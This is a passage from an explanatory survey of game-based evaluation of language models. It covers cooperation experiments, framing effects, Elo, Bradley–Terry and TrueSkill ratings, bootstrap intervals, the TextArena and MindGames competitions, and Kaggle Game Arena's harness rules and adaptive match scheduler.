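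In a third experiment, the agents could not see one another's earnings, other public messages, or their own earlier notes. GPT-5 mini's output rose by 49%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. Some models may treat a public scoreboard as a contest, while others use it to coordinate. But because all three kinds of information were hidden at once, the experiment can't show which one mattered.

More capable models did not cooperate better or worse overall. The correlation between output and a general capability rating was 0.16, but with only eight models, the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship. All eight date from 2025 or earlier.

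### Sharing a resource over time

In GovSim, a 2024 fishing simulation by Piatti and colleagues, agents discuss their catches after fishing each month. Few of the 2024 models kept the fish stock from collapsing. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger closed models did so more often. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of fishing.

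GovSim can also give agents a hint about what would happen to the lake if everyone took as much as they plan to. Yuan and colleagues left out both the hint and the discussion, because the hint supplies the reasoning they wanted to test. Results with and without these aids therefore measure different abilities.

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* tested eight models from four providers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In this version, each of five agents needs 7 units of fish per round and must leave the game if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. A full lake can supply 50 units a round and the group needs only 35, so restraint is easy. Even so, the lake lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left in only 72.5% of 40 runs, and only 52.5% of runs had no starvation. These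 figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results because this version adds the need for food.

The study then let agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose to 75%, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a harsher version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member but nearly always voted them down. At least one agent starved in 39 of 40 runs.

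This vote was not obviously uncooperative, because voters who refuse to expel a member are protecting that member, even though several may starve as a result. When the agents began with a shared reserve of 100 units, they could avoid both expulsion and starvation. They avoided starvation in 11 of 40 runs, and in ten of those all five members stayed. A survival score alone would not distinguish those ten runs from runs in which the group survived by expelling someone.

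### How wording changes cooperation

The fishing study also shows how much a result can depend on presentation. The same kind of removal law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. In another experiment, one sentence of framing changed how often agents accepted their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

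Setting a game in a story can have a similarly large effect. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns standard games into 1,535 high-stakes stories. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and racing a rival to build them. Of these stories, 490 are prisoner's dilemmas.

| Model | Cooperative choices in prisoner's dilemma stories |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% |
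| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in most of these stories but almost never in *CoopEval*'s bare games. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in about half of the stories but only 1.5% of the time in Affonso's games. The tests differ in their stakes, model settings and presentation of payoffs, among other things, so the comparison can't establish which difference matters most. But it does show that a model's cooperation rate in one test can't be assumed to hold in another.

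Some low scores in the stories are harder to justify than defection in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better choice whatever the partner does. In a stag hunt, the best reply to a partner who cooperates is to cooperate, yet GPT-5.2 chose the cooperative action in only 31% of those stories, which is a sign of caution or distrust.

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends raises cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with describing it as business. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it comes from reconstructing published rates, not from new experiments. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 5 points each, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 2. These payoffs are unusual because the pair earns more in total when only one player cooperates (12 points) than when both do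 (10), so more cooperation isn't always better for the pair.

Changing the wording sometimes has a smaller effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B still contributed a great deal. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but still tended to defect. The new version changed the story but left the actions morally neutral, which may be why it had less effect.

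To find out what causes a change in a model's behavior, a tester needs to vary one thing at a time. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints two sets of instructions for the same ten-round game. One names the prisoner's dilemma and calls the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other leaves out the name, calls the partner a participant, and describes defection as exploiting the other person for personal gain. If a model behaves differently under the second set, the cause could be the missing name, the new description of the partner or the moral language. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares similar versions and separately changes how the prompt presents the history of earlier rounds, which testers often leave unexamined.

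A new test benefits from running each game with at least a neutral wording, a realistic story and a version that names the game, and reporting the results separately. It should also vary the agent's stated goal and report those results separately. An agent that defects when told to maximise its own points may cooperate when told to maximise the group's, and one that defects under both instructions has a more serious problem. If the agent will eventually work without being told whose gains to maximise, the tester should also include a version that leaves the goal open.

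## Turning match results into skill ratings

A win rate depends on the strength of the opponents, so an agent that wins 60% of its games against strong opponents may be better than one that wins 80% against weak ones. Skill ratings account for this. They are set so that the difference between two agents' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Most arenas for language models calculate ratings with Elo, the Bradley–Terry model or TrueSkill.

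### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo developed this method for chess players. It assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, then A should beat C nine times as often as it loses. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so a single number per agent is enough. On the usual scale, every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If d is an agent's rating minus its opponent's, then

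odds of winning = 10^(d/400).

A probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the agent's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An agent should therefore win 64% of its games against an opponent rated 100 points lower, 76% if the gap is 200 points, and 91% if it is 400.

After each match, the agent's rating changes according to the rule

new rating = old rating + K(S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets the size of the steps. If the ratings are already right, the changes cancel out on average. The agent gains K(1 − E) in a fraction E of its games and loses KE in the rest. The rule also follows from the win probability. The logarithm of the probability of the latest result has a slope of (ln 10/400)(S − E) with respect to the agent's rating, so each update moves the rating in the direction that makes that result more probable.

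Suppose an agent rated 1600 loses to one rated 1400, with K = 32. The favourite's expected score was 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.76 and its actual score was 0, so its rating changes by 32 × (0 − 0.76), or about −24 points, to 1576. The winner gains the same 24 points and rises to 1424. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only about 8 points.

K stays the same however many games an agent has played, so the ratings never quite settle. If an agent of constant strength keeps playing evenly matched opponents with correct, fixed ratings, its rating will vary around the true value with a standard deviation of about 50 points when K is 32. A smaller K reduces this variation, but a new agent takes longer to reach its true rating.

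### Fitting all the results at once

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, has the same win probability as Elo. Each agent i has a strength γᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

The formula R = 400 log₁₀ γ converts a strength to the Elo scale. Instead of updating after each match, the software looks for the strengths that make the whole set of results most probable. At that point, each agent's actual number of wins equals the number the model predicts from the opponents it played. Kaggle Game Arena uses this method, as Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe. Its software starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

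γᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [Nᵢⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)]

until the values stop changing. Here Wᵢ is the number of games i has won and Nᵢⱼ is the number it has played against j.

If A wins 30 of 40 games against B, the best-fitting odds are 30 to 10, or 3 to 1, which puts A 400 × log₁₀ 3 = 191 Elo points above B. The standard error of the win rate is √(0.75 × 0.25/40) = 0.068, so the 95% range is about 0.62 to 0.88, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 80 to 350 points. Forty games are enough to show that A is stronger, but too few to measure the gap precisely.

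The fit can also compare agents that have never played each other. If B wins 30 of 40 games against C, the model puts A 382 points above C and predicts that A would win 90% of their games. This assumes that a single number can describe an agent's strength, which fails when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The fit has no finite best estimate for an agent that has won every game, because a higher strength always fits the results better. Software usually handles this by adding a small penalty for extreme values.

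Fitting all games at once, as Bradley–Terry does, suits a language model whose weights are fixed, because its first game is as informative as its latest. Elo gives more weight to recent games. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 and A again wins 30 of 40, with K = 32. If A wins all 30 before losing 10 in a row, Elo leaves it about 50 points behind B. If the 10 losses come first, A finishes about 370 points ahead. Bradley–Terry puts A 191 points ahead in both cases. Elo's weighting is often useful for people, who may improve or get rusty. Plomecka and colleagues prefer to fit all games at once because their models don't change, and they enter a model as a new competitor if its harness changes.

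#### Draws

Game Arena counts a draw as half a win and half a loss, so 20 wins and 20 draws produce the same 191-point gap as 30 wins and 10 losses, even though the first record has no losses. The 95% range is narrower for the first record, at about 125 to 272 points, because scores of 1 and ½ vary less than scores of 1 and 0. Other versions of the model have a separate parameter for draws and can predict how often they happen.

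In some tests, the designer has to decide what counts as a draw. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had language models set one another questions about what a piece of code would output, and compared two scoring rules. Under the first, two models drew if their success rates on a question were within 5 percentage points of each other. Under the second, they drew if both passed or both failed a threshold of 55%. Success rates of 80% and 60% therefore count as a win under the first rule and a draw under the second. The first rule separated the models more clearly because it uses more of the information in the scores.

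#### Differences and separate pools

Only differences between ratings have meaning. Adding 500 points to every agent's rating leaves the predictions unchanged, so whoever publishes the ratings has to choose a zero point. In Game Arena's ratings for individual games, the weakest model gets zero. Gemini 4 Carbon leads in both chess, with 1,648 points, and Four in a Row, with 995. Its higher chess rating doesn't show that it is better at chess than at Four in a Row, because each rating measures its distance from the weakest model in that game.

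The same problem affects two groups of agents that have never played each other. Raising every rating in one group by the same amount would not change how well the model fits the results, so an agent rated 1700 in one group may be weaker than an agent rated 1500 in the other. To compare them, a tester needs matches between the groups, or some agents that have played in both.

### TrueSkill

Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel introduced TrueSkill in 2006 to match players in competitive games. It stores an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ for each agent. New agents usually start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (about 8.33). The method assumes that an agent's performance in a game is its skill plus random noise with a standard deviation β, usually 25/6, and that the better performance wins.

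For a match between two agents with no possibility of a draw, the update uses four quantities:

- c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂², the combined variance of skill and performance;
- t = (winner's μ − loser's μ) / c, which is negative after an upset;
- v = φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at t and Φ is the area under it to the left of t;
- w = v(v + t).

The winner's μ rises and the loser's μ falls by σ²v/c, where σ is that agent's own. The update then multiplies each agent's variance σ² by 1 − σ²w/c². An upset makes v larger, so the skill estimates move further.

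In a first match between two new agents, σ² is 69.4 for both and c² is 34.7 + 138.9 = 173.6, so c is 13.2. The agents have equal means, so t = 0, v = 0.80 and w = 0.64. The winner's estimate rises by 69.4 × 0.80/13.2 = 4.2 points to 29.2, and the loser's falls by the same amount to 20.8. Both variances fall to 69.4 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.64) = 51.8, so each agent's uncertainty drops to 7.2.

With Elo, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, whereas TrueSkill changes the less certain rating more. If a new agent beats an established one that has the same mean but an uncertainty of 1, the new agent gains 5.4 points and the established one loses less than 0.1. With TrueSkill's standard settings, once the uncertainties are small, a gap of about 4.2 points gives the stronger agent a 76% chance of winning, the same as a gap of 200 points in Elo.

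TrueSkill ratings still depend on the order of the games, though less so as uncertainty falls. Gould and colleagues addressed this by averaging each model's rating over the last 100 updates. Another option is to shuffle the games many times and recalculate the ratings for each order.

### Bootstrap intervals and overlapping ranks

A bootstrap interval shows how much a rating might have differed by chance. The software randomly draws the same number of games as in the original results, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some games appear several times and others not at all. It fits the ratings to this new set, repeats the process hundreds of times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the ratings. For 30 wins in 40 games, the middle 95% of the resamples have between 24 and 35 wins, so the rating gap ranges from 70 to 338 points. This is close to the range calculated earlier.

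Game Arena uses 500 resamples. The chess ratings from November 2026 are an example of how to read the results. The last column is calculated from the ratings.

| Model | Chess rating | 95% interval | Expected score against the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 | 1,608–1,687 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,459 | 1,422–1,496 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 | 1,400–1,467 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,399 | 1,352–1,438 | 54% |
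| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,372 | 1,334–1,406 | |

Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly first. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra are only 22 points apart, and their intervals overlap for more than half their width, so these games aren't enough to tell which is better.

Two ratings can be reliably different even when their intervals overlap. The intervals of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash share the range from 1,422 to 1,438, but the order would reverse only if both ratings were wrong in opposite directions. Their intervals extend about 37 and 43 points on each side. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is √(37² + 43²), or about 57 points, slightly less than the gap of 61. It is better to subtract one rating from the other in every resample and check whether the interval for the difference includes zero.

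When Plomecka and colleagues did this for the overall ratings of 39 models, they could separate 691 of the 741 pairs, but only 11 of the 38 pairs in adjacent places. The broad order was therefore reliable, but the ratings usually couldn't establish which of two adjacent models was better. A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving a range of ranks, such as second or third for Gemini 3.8 Flash in chess.

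More games may not produce a clear winner. In an earlier chess tournament, each of 18 models played 680 games. The top two finished 6.7 points apart, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −62 to +67.

### TextArena

TextArena is an open-source collection of text games with an online ladder, where models play against one another and against people. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes 74 games: 16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for more. They include word puzzles, board games, and games of bluffing and negotiation. At the time, the team had evaluated 283 models, including 64 that the platform hosted itself.

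The ladder uses TrueSkill because it handles teams and games with different numbers of players, and tracks how uncertain a newcomer's rating is. It also reached a reliable estimate faster than Elo in the team's experiments. IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* reports the standings in 2025, after more than 100,000 games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was first with 29.6 points, followed by Qwen-Max with 28.1 and Gemini 2.0 with 27.5. On TrueSkill's standard settings, a 1.5-point lead means Claude 3.5 Sonnet would beat Qwen-Max in about 60% of games.

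TextArena also reports scores for ten skills, such as bluffing, persuasion and memory. Each game has up to five weighted skill labels, and a model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the games with that label. A model may therefore get a high bluffing score by doing well in games labeled for bluffing, even if it doesn't bluff well. The ratings also reflect how well models follow rules and formats. Guertler and colleagues note that some reasoning models reveal their cards or roles during play.

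All human players share a single entry called "Humanity". It shows whether a model ranks above or below the people who have used the site, but it treats a changing group as one player. Suppose half of the human games against a model come from people who win 90% of the time and half from people who win 10%. Humanity would win half its games and get the same rating as the model, although on the Elo scale one group is 382 points above the model and the other 382 points below. TrueSkill's uncertainty would shrink as games accumulated, so the rating would look precise even though it described neither group. People also choose when to visit and what to play, so a change in Humanity's rating may only mean that different people played. To compare models with experts or typical adults, a tester would have to recruit those groups and rate them separately.

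### The MindGames competition

MindGames, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, ran on TextArena's software. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games.

| Game | Players | What they do | Final-stage games with an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Secretly divide troops among three battlefields, over several rounds | 8.5% |
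| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 3 | Talk, then cooperate or defect with each opponent | 0% |
| Codenames | 4, in two teams | Give one-word clues so that a teammate can pick the right words | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Find the two secret mafia members, or avoid being found | 50.3% |

The first three games made up a generalisation track, and Secret Mafia had its own track. Each track had an efficient division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and an unlimited division for any model. From July to October, teams could revise their agents on an open ladder. For the final stage, the organisers froze the submissions, reset the ratings and required at least 50 games in Secret Mafia and 30 in each of the other games.

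The team In2AI won both divisions of the generalisation track with the same small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that it had trained on the games by reinforcement learning. In the unlimited division, this model finished ahead of agents built on GPT-5. Training penalised invalid moves and gave credit only for decisions with observable consequences. In Secret Mafia, RLGaming won the efficient division, also with a trained model, and Phoebus won the unlimited division using GPT-5-mini without further training. Phoebus put the model inside a harness that analysed the other players, recorded who had accused or defended whom, and chose a tone for each message.

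Training on the games was common among the leading small models, while most leading entries in the unlimited division relied on a stronger model and a good harness. Extra components didn't always help. When one team added a memory and deduction module to an untrained model, the model's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the model was trained on examples from a stronger model, the same design won 45% of its games.

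The final scores in the generalisation track are averages of three TrueSkill ratings. In2AI won the efficient division by a wide margin, 34.2 points to 26.8. In the unlimited division it beat RLGaming by only 0.9 points, 38.0 to 37.1. The published uncertainties imply a standard error of about 1.2 for that difference, so the unlimited win could easily have been luck. Even a tie there would be impressive for a model of that size.

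Win rates and ratings can't show which of two agents is better if the agents played in separate pools. In Secret Mafia, the winner of the unlimited division won 82.7% of its games and had a rating of 13.9, while the winner of the efficient division, a separate pool, won 73.1% and had a rating of 27.2.

The prisoner's dilemma ratings don't measure cooperation, because they count only the players with the highest total at the end of a game as winners and all the others as losers. Three players who cooperate for five rounds get 30 points each, and three who always defect get 10 each, but both games are recorded as a three-way tie for first place. One defector among two cooperators gets 50 and wins outright. Tit for tat would have had little chance of a high rating under this rule, since it won Axelrod's tournament without outscoring any opponent in an individual match.

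### Faults of a live ladder

On a live ladder, agents can join at any time and their ratings change as they play. This is convenient for entrants, but it makes the ratings depend on who plays whom and when.

An agent can raise its rating by repeatedly beating weak opponents, even though ratings are supposed to account for opponents' strength. Suppose an agent never loses to a baseline program whose Elo rating is fixed at 600 points below the agent's starting rating. Because the formula predicts a few losses that don't happen, the agent gains about 1 point for its next win and about 130 points over 200 wins (with K = 32). On the first MindGames ladder, baseline agents were always available, and Wang and colleagues found that entrants could inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating these agents. For the final stage, they matched submitted agents mainly with one another.

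The mix of opponents also affects ratings when software fits all the results at once. Plomecka and colleagues simulated adding models to Game Arena with a larger share of close matches than in the real data. This lowered the overall ratings of the top three models by 61 to 71 points. Each model's advantage over an opponent varied from game to game, so a single rating per model could not fit all the results, and the best-fitting ratings depended on which matches had been played.

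Ratings based on too few games can put lucky agents at the top. In the unlimited division's final Codenames table, entries that had played only one to five games took the first six places. The leader had won its only game, and its rating was 31.4 with an uncertainty of 6.7. The highest-ranked entry that met the 30-game minimum was seventh, with a rating of 30.4 and an uncertainty of 1.4 after 75 games. One safeguard is to rank agents by their rating minus three times its uncertainty (μ − 3σ), which would give these two entries scores of 11.3 and 26.2.

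Opponents' mistakes can also decide a ranking. In the efficient division of Secret Mafia, RLGaming's winning agent made an error in 4 of its 130 games, but at least one other player made an error in 129. Games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mainly reflects which agents survived other players' errors. The problem must have been much worse in the efficient division, where each of the top five agents had only one error-free game, than in Secret Mafia overall, where about half of the games were error-free.

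They consider the Colonel Blotto ranking much more reliable, and it is for the top three small models, but the lower ranks have the same fault. The fourth-placed agent, from the team Corleone, won 73 of its 183 games, but 71 of those wins came from opponents forfeiting through invalid moves. It won only 2 of the 112 games that were played properly. The fifth-placed agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games, so its low rating shows only that it couldn't produce valid moves. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors because the software replaced every invalid move with cooperation, which would make a malfunctioning agent look cooperative. Testers can expose these problems by publishing the number of forfeits beside each rating and recalculating the ratings without the affected games.

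A rating may also change when new agents arrive, even if the agent stays the same. As Game Arena grew from 23 models to 39, GPT-5.5's overall rating fell from 311 to 284, although the organisers had fixed the average rating of 15 unchanged models to keep the scale steady. Its two 95% intervals, 302–319 and 277–290, don't overlap, because a bootstrap interval accounts for luck in the games played but not for the choice of opponents. The order of the 15 models was much more stable than their ratings, with only 2 of 105 pairs swapping places. Changes to the harness had larger effects. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 46 to 147 after one update, so a ladder needs to show the harness version as well as the model's name.

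One way to keep ratings comparable as entrants change is to use a fixed set of opponents. Wang and colleagues have released seven of the leading small agents from MindGames, three for the generalisation track and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 scheduled games against them, and only its own rating changes, so two agents tested a year apart face the same opposition. The test is still rough. For an agent that wins half of its 30 Colonel Blotto games, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, or 130 Elo points, either way. That game also has only three opponents, so an agent may do well because its play happens to work against those three.

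## Running fair matches at an affordable cost

Anyone who runs a tournament between language models has to decide what each model sees, what happens when it breaks the rules, who moves first and how many games each pair plays. Kaggle Game Arena is a useful example because its developers have published their rules, code and costs. It opened with chess in August 2025, when Google promised open-source harnesses and a ranking in which every model would play every other (*Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*). In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf. By November the platform was rating 39 models in ten games.

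### What the models see

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness for the first three games. In chess, each prompt gives the position in a standard one-line notation, every move so far, the model's colour, and an instruction to play its strongest move. The list of moves isn't needed to choose a move, but it is included because some early models misread the position notation and coped better with the list. The instruction is included because a model might otherwise aim for a friendly or entertaining game.

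The poker game is two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Both players start every hand with 100 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The prompt shows the model's cards, the chips, the betting, and the history of earlier hands in the 100-hand episode. After each hand, the harness reveals both players' private cards, even if someone folded, so the models can learn each other's habits faster than in an ordinary game.

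The two games treat illegal moves differently.

| | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt list the legal moves? | No | No |
| Retries after an illegal move | 3 | 1 |
| After the last retry fails | The model loses the game | The harness checks (passes without betting) if it can, and otherwise folds the hand |
| Amount of play per pair | 40 games | 20,000 hands |

After an illegal chess move, the harness sends the agent a notice that the move was not legal and a request for another, without explaining what was wrong or suggesting alternatives.

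### How illegal moves affect a rating

The number of retries can greatly affect how often a model forfeits. In Game Arena's chess games, each side has about 42 turns. Suppose each of a model's attempts has an independent 10% chance of being illegal. With no retries, the model would forfeit 1 − 0.9⁴², or 99%, of the games that would otherwise last 42 turns. With three retries per turn, it would forfeit only if four attempts in a row were illegal, which would happen on one turn in 10,000, or in about 0.4% of games. If 30% of its attempts were illegal, it would still forfeit 29% of games with three retries.

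Retries help less than the calculation suggests because errors are not random. A model that misunderstands a position may make the same mistake four times. A common mistake was to propose a move that failed to get the king out of check. Among the models that needed many retries, only about 10–20% of retries came in the first half of a game, probably because the models had memorised standard openings. The Gemini 3 models averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten.

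A chess rating from this harness therefore combines two abilities, finding good moves and tracking the board well enough to make legal ones. For some models, tracking the board has mattered more. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Game Arena chess competition came from illegal moves.

In poker, a model that fails its retry loses at most one hand out of thousands, so following the rules affects the result much less than in chess. But a forced fold looks the same in the chip count as a cautious decision to fold, so a tester who wants to study playing style has to record forced folds separately. A model may rank higher in poker than in chess partly because the penalty is milder.

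### When changing the harness changes the ranking

*ChessArena* (2025) ranks some models twice, once with a list of legal moves in the prompt and once without. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model trained for the game, came 5th with the list and 28th without it. Without the list, its rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 30.7%. It won seven games under each condition, all by checkmate with the list and all by forfeit without it. Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking, a stronger model, fell only from 3rd to 6th.

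Format errors can far outnumber illegal moves. In one of the same study's modes, the software couldn't read 51.1% of o3's replies because of their format, while only 1.6% were illegal chess moves.

Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program for each of 145 TextArena games to check whether its moves were legal. The model tested each program in the game and revised it using the error messages until the game accepted every move. During play, the program rejected illegal moves and prompted the model for another. In 16 two-player games, with 40 matches of each, Flash with its checkers won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Pro played without a checker, so the win rates alone don't show that Flash is the better strategist.

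The wording of the prompt also affects win rates. In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini against three other models. In the card game Briscola, it won 0.3% of games with TextArena's default prompt, 30.4% when told to reason step by step, and 45.1% when told to explore several lines of reasoning. In a negotiation game, the same changes lowered its win rate from 31.3% to 27.8% and 26.3%, respectively. The researchers found that even small changes to a prompt could reverse the ranking of models, and they recommend reporting results for several prompts.

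Game Arena's ratings show the effect on a larger scale. When its organisers re-entered eight models with an updated harness, each gained between 21 and 101 Elo points. Among the 23 models in the original ranking, 34 of 253 pairs changed order and one model moved eight places. New opponents also affected these ratings, but the order of the 15 models that kept their old harness barely changed.

Listing the legal moves suits a test of strategy, but not a test of whether a model can follow the rules unaided. Running the test with and without the list shows how much each ability contributes. As a compromise, *LLM CHESS* (2025) lets the model ask for the board or the legal moves before it plays. This makes an illegal move harder to excuse, but the test then also measures whether the model asks for this information.

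### Swapping seats and varying the openings

Many games favour one seat. In Dark Hex, two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing the other's stones. Plomecka and colleagues cite Kaggle's figure that the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games. At that rate, a model that always moved first would look 82 Elo points stronger than an equally skilled opponent.

The remedy is for each model to play both seats equally often. In Game Arena's chess, each model plays 20 games as White and 20 as Black against each opponent. When a game's starting position is random, the software also has the two models play each position twice, swapping seats for the second game. Otherwise, one model might move first from the easier positions.

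Seat swapping removes the bias but can't make every game informative. In Four in a Row, the first player can always win with perfect play, so two perfect players would each win one game in every swapped pair. A player that plays perfectly when it moves first but loses quickly when it moves second would get the same score against a perfect opponent.

Another problem in chess was that the models kept choosing the Sicilian Defence from the normal starting position, so the ranking might reflect how well each model had memorised one opening. Similar games also provide less evidence than varied ones. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore added a version in which each game starts from one of 20 popular openings, after one move by each side. Only the top two models swapped places, and their uncertainty intervals overlapped widely in both versions. Familiarity with the Sicilian therefore doesn't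 explain the original order.

### Replaying poker deals

In poker, a fair match also requires both players to have the same luck with the cards. Game Arena does this with duplicate poker. Software shuffles the cards for a 100-hand episode in advance, and the two models play the episode twice, swapping seats and cards the second time.

Suppose model A gets a pair of aces and wins 40 chips. In the replay, model B gets the aces and wins 25. The aces were an advantage to whoever held them, but A made 15 more chips from them than B did, so A finishes 15 ahead over the two hands. In general, if s is A's advantage in skill and L is the luck of the deal, A's two results are

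s + L + e₁ and s − L + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are whatever else varies. The average is s + (e₁ + e₂)/2, and L has disappeared.

The other variation remains, partly because the two games unfold differently. One model may fold a hand that the other plays to the end. Each model also adapts to the history of the episode, which differs in the replay. Plomecka and colleagues found that accounting for the pairing made the uncertainty intervals about 10% narrower in poker and 12% narrower in Bargaining, a negotiation game. Achieving the same precision by playing more games would have required about 23% more in poker and 28% more in Bargaining. These figures are based only on who won each episode, so the benefit could be different for the number of chips won.

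### How many games each pair needs

The standard error of an average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result and n is the number of independent results. A chess game scores 1, ½ or 0, so σ is at most 0.5. Over 40 games, the standard error is at most 0.5/√40 = 0.079, which gives a 95% margin of at most about ±15.5 percentage points. A model with a 200-point Elo advantage should score 76%, which is 26 points above an even score and well outside that margin. With a 100-point advantage, the expected score is 64%, only 14 points above even, so 40 games are too few to reliably show which model is stronger.

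Poker needs many more hands because a single hand is short and depends heavily on the cards, and a player can win or lose anything from one blind to 100 on it. This variation can be estimated from the published results, in which GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands over 180,000 hands, with a 95% interval from 40 to 54. The margin of 7 implies a standard error of about 3.6. Since the hands form 1,800 episodes, the standard deviation of one episode is about 3.6 × √1,800, or roughly 150 big blinds.

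| Hands played | 95% margin, in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| 40 | ±465 |
| 4,000 | ±46 |
| 20,000 | ±21 |
| 180,000 | ±7 |

In the ten-model poker ranking, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than 17 big blinds per 100 hands. Forty hands are far too few to detect gaps this small. Each pair played 20,000 hands, but it would take about 86,000 to reliably identify the better of two models if its advantage is only 10 big blinds per 100 hands. The overall ranking is more precise because each model played nine opponents, for a total of 180,000 hands.

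The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of matches, so halving it takes four times as many. Google originally planned more than a hundred chess matches per pair, which would have cut the margin from 15.5 to about 10 percentage points. This soon becomes expensive with many models, because a full round-robin of 39 models has 741 pairs in each game, and a new entrant adds 39 more.

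### A scheduler that stops when the order is clear

Playing the same number of games for every pair of models wastes money on one-sided matches. Game Arena now uses an adaptive scheduler, which Plomecka and colleagues described in November 2026. The scheduler starts with a target number of games for each pair and reduces it once the stronger model can be identified with confidence. The target, which applies to each seat order separately, is 20 in most games, 40 in Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 100 episodes in poker. About every four minutes, the software goes through these steps for each game.

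1. **Count the games.** For each pair and seat order, the scheduler counts the games that have finished or are still in progress, so it doesn't order the same game twice.
2. **Fit the strengths.** It fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the finished games, with a small penalty on extreme strengths.
3. **Estimate confidence in the order.** For each pair that has played, it takes the difference in strength d and the variance V of that difference, and calculates q = Φ(|d|/√V), where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve. If two models are 103 Elo points apart with a standard error of 50, q = Φ(2.06), or 0.98. For a pair that has never played, q is 0.5.
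4. **Reduce the target.** If q is 0.95 or less, the target T stays the same. Above that, the scheduler calculates x = (q − 0.95)/0.05 and rounds (1 − x³)T down to a whole number.
5. **Order the missing games.** It compares the new target with the count from the first step and requests the difference, up to a limit for each update. If a game has been scheduled in only one seat order, the matching game stays on the list however confident the scheduler becomes.

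In the paper's example, q is 0.98 and the target T is 100 games. Then x = 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 and x³ = 0.216, so the scheduler keeps 1 − 0.216 = 78.4% of the target and rounds down to 78 games. If it has already ordered 60 games, it orders 18 more.

Because x is cubed, the target falls slowly at first and then quickly.

| Confidence in the order | Target, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or less | 100 |
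| 0.96 | 99 |
| 0.97 | 93 |
| 0.98 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 48 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

A pair may need few direct games if both models have played many of the same opponents, because those results also reduce V. If later results make their order less certain, the target rises and the pair starts playing again. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

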